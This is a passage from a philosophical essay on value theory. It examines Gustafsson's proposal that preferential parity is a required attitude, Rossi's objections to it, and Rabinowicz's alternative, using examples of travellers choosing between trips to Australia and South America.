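Rossi also considers defining preferential parity as preferring x to y or preferring y to x. Both attitudes are familiar, so the definition is not mysterious. But a person is also required to have one of these preferences when x is better than y, so the definition would put a hundred dollars on a par with fifty.

A natural repair is to add that neither preference is required on its own. Two things would then be on a par when a person must prefer one of them but may prefer either. This avoids the absurd result, but the repaired analysis uses permission as well as requirement. It also covers only one of Rabinowicz's four kinds of parity, the one in which either preference is permissible but indifference and a gap are both forbidden.

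Rossi notes the conflict with the non-irrationality principle and also objects that the definition makes parity derive from the standard relations, although Gustafsson means to be neutral about whether it does.

### Keeping one thing or swapping it for another

Gustafsson's *An Extended Framework for Preference Relations* (2011) develops the swap framework of his licentiate thesis. It is the obvious place to look for a reply to Rossi's criticism of him, although it was published earlier. The traditional framework analyses a preference between x and y by one hypothetical choice between them, whereas Gustafsson uses two. In one, a person has x and can keep it or swap it for y. In the other, she has y and can keep it or swap it for x.

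If in each choice she may insist on keeping what she has, insist on swapping, or be content with either, there are nine combinations.

| When she has x | When she has y | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| keeps x | swaps y for x | preference for x |
| swaps x for y | keeps y | preference for y |
| content with either | content with either | indifference |
| keeps x | keeps y | attachment to whatever she has |
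| swaps x for y | swaps y for x | attraction to whatever she lacks |
| keeps x | content with either | a leaning towards x |
| content with either | swaps y for x | a leaning towards x |
| swaps x for y | content with either | a leaning towards y |
| content with either | keeps y | a leaning towards y |

Gustafsson uses the framework to characterise relations such as "incommensurateness" and "instability", which may hold when neither preference nor indifference does. The names suit a person who always keeps what she has and one who always swaps, respectively.

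Parity is symmetric, so a pattern that favours x or y can't match it. Always swapping is a poor match too, since it would be strange to require a traveller to swap Australia for South America and then want to swap back. Always keeping what one has is more promising. A traveller with a ticket to South America might refuse to swap it for A, or even for A+. If she had either Australian ticket instead, she might refuse to swap it for South America, although she would gladly swap A for A+. Her choices would then have the structure of the small-improvement argument.

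But people also keep what they have for other reasons. A traveller who has not resolved a conflict between wildlife and ruins may keep her ticket because she sees no sufficient reason to change. Economists have also found that people often demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, which they call the endowment effect, so attachment to a ticket may have nothing to do with how the trips compare. And a person who holds two trips on a par need not be attached to her ticket. She might be content to swap A for S or S for A, just as an indifferent person would be. The difference might show only when she is offered A+ or S and is still content with either.

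We therefore cannot infer the underlying attitude from the pattern of two choices. Like Rabinowicz's earlier account, the swap framework is also hard to apply to things that nobody can have or exchange. It is hard to say what it would mean to keep Mozart or swap him for Michelangelo, yet the comparison between them helped lead Chang to believe in parity.

### Two orderings in one person's mind

In a footnote to *From Values to Probabilities*, Rabinowicz suggests an account of preferential parity. In his intersection model, each permissible state of mind is a single preference ordering. He would replace each such ordering with a non-empty set of orderings. A person then holds x and y on a par if her set contains an ordering that ranks x above y and another that ranks y above x.

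For example, a traveller's set might contain both orderings that illustrated the intersection model, one favouring Australia and the other South America. She then holds A and S on a par, and also A+ and S, but not A+ and A, because neither ordering ranks A above A+. This account therefore avoids the main defect of "preferring one or the other", which counted any preference as parity.

On the most promising of these accounts, a person holds two things on a par when she has two opposed orderings of them in mind. This account has two difficulties. First, such a person seems much like someone who wavers, and Rabinowicz elsewhere describes a preferential gap partly as wavering between possible resolutions of a conflict without taking a definite stand. To treat her attitude as a positive one, Gustafsson would have to explain how she differs from someone who wavers, perhaps by saying that she has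 finished deliberating and endorses both orderings. Second, the attitude is built out of standard preferences, which fits badly with the possibility that parity is a basic relation.

Rabinowicz worries that adding new attitudes might never end. If each of his fifteen value relations had its own attitude, those fifteen attitudes would yield 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 value relations, each of which might seem to need its own attitude in turn. To avoid this, he accepts only attitudes that we can distinguish from one another in concept and in experience.

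Rabinowicz's way of counting value relations conflicts with symmetry. With n positions there are 2^n − 1 relations, which is more than n whenever n is at least 2, so adding attitudes to a finite list never makes the two numbers equal. Gustafsson avoids the conflict by counting only required attitudes, so five attitudes give five value relations and fifteen give fifteen. But he then has to deny that a pattern of permissions is ever enough for a value relation, even when a traveller may prefer either of two trips and no particular attitude to them is required.

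## Whether required parity leaves room for opposite permitted preferences

On Rabinowicz's definition of parity, one traveller may prefer the trip to Australia and another the trip to South America without either making a mistake. Gustafsson agrees that this can happen, but his analysis seems to rule it out by requiring both travellers to hold the trips on a par in preference. A traveller who prefers either trip to the other then seems to have the wrong attitude.

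If his analysis has this consequence, it fails for the cases that led people to believe in parity, and its simplicity would be little reason to accept it.

### One required attitude and several permissible ones

As Rossi reports, Gustafsson answers that the objection wrongly assumes that a person who is required to have one preference relation between two things is not permitted to have any other. A driver who is required to wear a seat belt may still have the radio on or off. Similarly, a traveller might be required to hold A and S on a par and still be permitted to prefer either, provided that she can prefer one while holding them on a par.

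Gustafsson thinks opposite preferences can both be permissible even when parity is required. When neither trip is better, no preference between them is required. But preferring A may be permissible, and so may preferring S, because each preference is compatible with holding the trips "weakly" on a par, in a looser, everyday sense of the phrase.

A small model shows that this proposal is consistent. Suppose that exactly three states of mind are permissible:

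| Traveller | Holds A and S weakly on a par? | Preference between A and S |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | prefers A |
| Ben | yes | prefers S |
| Cara | yes | indifferent |

An attitude is required if it occurs in every permissible state, and permissible if it occurs in at least one. Weak parity occurs in all three states, so it is required. Preferring A, preferring S and being indifferent each occur in only one state, so each is permissible but not required. On the analysis that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz share, neither trip is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

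The model can also include A+ and S+, the trips with a $100 discount. Let Ann and Ben have the two orderings that illustrated the intersection model, so that Ann ranks both Australian trips first and Ben ranks both South American trips first. Let Cara be indifferent between A+ and S+ and between A and S, but prefer each discounted trip to both full-price ones. A+ is then better than A but not better than S, as in the small-improvement argument.

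Gustafsson's non-irrationality principle, as Rossi applies it, requires a fourth state. In the model, neither trip is better and they are not equally good, yet everyone must either prefer one or be indifferent. The principle forbids this combination. Gustafsson can avoid the conflict by adding a traveller, Dan, who holds the trips weakly on a par but neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Weak parity is still required, and both preferences remain permissible. Rabinowicz would say that Dan has a preferential gap, whereas Gustafsson can say that Dan has the settled attitude of parity.

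However, the model does not show that anyone could be in these states, because "holds A and S weakly on a par" is only a label in it. The model would be just as consistent if we replaced that label with "has heard of both trips", even though having heard of two trips is not a way of comparing them.

Required weak parity also does not guarantee that opposite preferences are permissible. If Ben's state were not permissible, weak parity would still be required, but nobody would be permitted to prefer S. For Rabinowicz, parity consists in the permissibility of opposite preferences, whereas Gustafsson's analysis allows but does not imply that they are permissible. Gustafsson could explain their permissibility as Rabinowicz does, by saying that there are several defensible ways to weigh wildlife against ruins, but this explanation does not use the attitude he has added.

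### Attitudes that can and can't go together

Rossi bases his criticism on two principles about a person who is required to have a certain preference relation between two things:

- if that relation can't hold together with another, she is required not to have the other;
- if it can hold together with another, there are cases in which she is permitted to have the other.

The exclusion principle follows from what "required" means. If every permissible state includes one attitude, no permissible state includes an attitude that is incompatible with it. The compatibility principle is less secure, because two attitudes can be compatible even though it is never right to combine them. Someone who ought to be grateful for a favour can also resent the friend who did it, but that does not make the resentment permissible. However, Gustafsson needs only one kind of case in which parity and a preference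 are permissible together, so the principle does not have to hold in general.

Rossi finds even this ad hoc. The standard preference relations exclude one another by definition, and he sees no independent reason to expect preferential parity to be different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually regard preference and indifference as incompatible because of what the two words mean.

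But the encyclopedia also defines weak preference. A person weakly prefers x to y if she either prefers x or is indifferent between them. If preference for x and indifference are both permissible for some pair, and nothing else is, then weak preference is required. Rabinowicz would say that x is at least as good as y. This value relation matches a single required attitude and still lets people differ, which is the structure Gustafsson wants for parity.

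Gustafsson's comparison with weak preference only partly helps him. Weak preference is compatible with preference and indifference because we define it in terms of them. If preferential parity were just an indeterminate standard preference, it might be compatible with them for a similar reason. But Rossi objects that this explanation assumes that parity is derived, and Gustafsson means to be neutral about that. If parity is basic, the compatibility remains unexplained.

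Indeterminate preference also describes the travellers poorly. Ann has decided that wildlife matters more to her than ruins, and she definitely prefers Australia. If holding the trips on a par meant having an indeterminate preference between them, she would lack the required attitude. Rabinowicz's suggestion that a person holds two things on a par when she has opposed orderings in mind has the same problem, because all of Ann's orderings may favour Australia.

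### What "weakly on a par" means

Gustafsson treats weak parity as a pre-theoretical notion. As Rossi describes it in his French paper, two things are weakly on a par in value when no standard value relation holds between them but one is, for example, slightly better than the other without being strictly better. Rossi says this is at worst incoherent, and Carlson likewise notes that "slightly better than" entails "better than". At best, Rossi thinks, Gustafsson has introduced a new value relation of approximate equality. By the symmetry principle, the matching attitude would be approximate indifference, and Rossi sees no reason why someone required to be approximately indifferent should also be permitted a strict preference.

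A more charitable reading avoids the contradiction by taking "on a par" in its everyday sense. In a Swedish article based on a lecture, Rabinowicz (2010) observes that people who describe two things as on a par often leave open exactly how they compare. The things may be equally good, or only about equally good, with one a little better. This everyday sense is broader than Chang's. It covers both cases, much as "about six feet tall" covers people who are exactly six feet and people who are an inch taller. Two things can therefore be on a par without one being both slightly better than the other and not better than it.

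Rossi's notes to his 2015 paper support this reading. He says that two equally good things may be weakly on a par, and that Gustafsson also allows weak parity to hold when none of the standard value relations holds.

On this reading, a corresponding attitude is easy to find. Someone may say that she likes two restaurants about equally but slightly prefers the Italian one. Rossi finds our ordinary understanding of value relations too ambiguous and confused to be the main evidence for the compatibility principle, and the fitting-attitude analysis is arguably an attempt to clarify and systematise that understanding. This is a good reason not to rely on the phrase "on a par", but it is less persuasive against a clear example. The small-improvement argument also starts from an everyday judgement about a particular case.

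The restaurant example is limited in a different way, because the preference in it is slight. Ann still prefers Australia when South America is $100 cheaper, and if she is devoted to wildlife, she might do so even when it is $2,000 cheaper. She would not say she likes the two trips about equally. Ben may be just as devoted to ruins, and just as reasonable. If holding two things weakly on a par means liking them about equally, both travellers lack the attitude Gustafsson says is required. His analysis would then allow mild differences of preference but not strong ones.

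### Rossi's dilemma

Rossi's most serious objection grants that a person can hold two things on a par and also have a standard preference between them. He defines a compound attitude, *c*: a person has *c* towards A and S if and only if she holds them on a par and prefers A. (His French paper uses indifference instead of preference.) One can set out the argument as follows:

1. A person can hold A and S weakly on a par and also prefer A, so *c* is a possible preference relation.
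2. Every preference relation has a corresponding value relation.
3. The value relation corresponding to *c* holds only if A and S are weakly on a par in value and A is better than S.
4. If two things are weakly on a par in value, no standard value relation holds between them.

The third premise is true because being required to have two attitudes together is equivalent to being required to have each of them (Req(p and q) if and only if Req(p) and Req(q)). But the fourth premise implies that nothing can be both weakly on a par with S and better than S, so no value relation that could match *c* ever holds.

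Gustafsson must therefore either give up the symmetry principle or deny that parity and preference are compatible. If he denies that they are compatible, the exclusion principle implies that anyone who is required to hold the trips on a par is forbidden to prefer either, so Ann's and Ben's preferences cannot be permitted on his analysis.

Gustafsson does not appear to have replied in print. PhilArchive's record of Rossi's 2015 paper lists no works that cite it, and Rossi's 2017 paper on Rabinowicz's analysis does not cite Gustafsson's article. But Gustafsson could question the second or fourth premise.

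The second premise is the half of the symmetry principle on which every preference relation has a corresponding value relation. Gustafsson could give it up and still hold that every value relation has a corresponding preference relation, since an attitude with no matching value relation would not contradict that claim. He needs only that claim to criticize Rabinowicz, who accepts a value relation, parity, with no matching attitude. But giving up the premise would be a loss for Gustafsson, because he argues that the symmetry holds in both directions.

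The fourth premise is doubtful if weak parity is the broad, everyday category. If equally good things can be weakly on a par, the version of the dilemma with indifference fails. If a slightly better thing can also be weakly on a par with a worse one, the version with preference fails too. The states of Ann, Ben and Cara show how the matching value relations would arise:

| Permissible states | Value relations between A and S |
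|---|---|
| Ann's, Ben's and Cara's | weakly on a par, with no standard relation |
| only Ann's | weakly on a par, and A is better |
| only Cara's | weakly on a par, and equally good |

When only Ann's state is permissible, *c* is required, and the corresponding value relation is being both weakly on a par and better. "At least as good as" is likewise compatible with "better", just as weak preference is compatible with preference.

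But if Gustafsson rejects the fourth premise, he no longer has an analysis of parity as Chang understands it. On her view, if two items are on a par, neither is better than the other, whereas weak parity can hold even when A is better than S. To analyse her relation, he needs a stricter attitude that is required only when no standard value relation holds.

If this stricter attitude excludes preferring A or S, then neither Ann nor Ben can have it, and both are at fault. If it is compatible with their preferences, Gustafsson must say that holding the trips strictly on a par and preferring A may be permissible together but can never be required together. Otherwise A could be both on a par with S and better than S. This restriction is coherent, and Rabinowicz considers similar ones on which sets of preference orderings can be permissible, but it needs an explanation.

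One explanation is that holding two things strictly on a par involves treating one's preference between them as optional. The traveller who sees her own weighting as optional has a similar attitude, although Rabinowicz regards it as a preference accompanied by a judgement, not as a further kind of preference. This explanation would make sense of why the attitude is fitting only when the preference really is optional. But the attitude would be fitting *because* opposite preferences are permissible, which is how Rabinowicz already defines parity. Gustafsson's definition would mention only a required attitude but would depend on permissible preferences to explain why that attitude is required.
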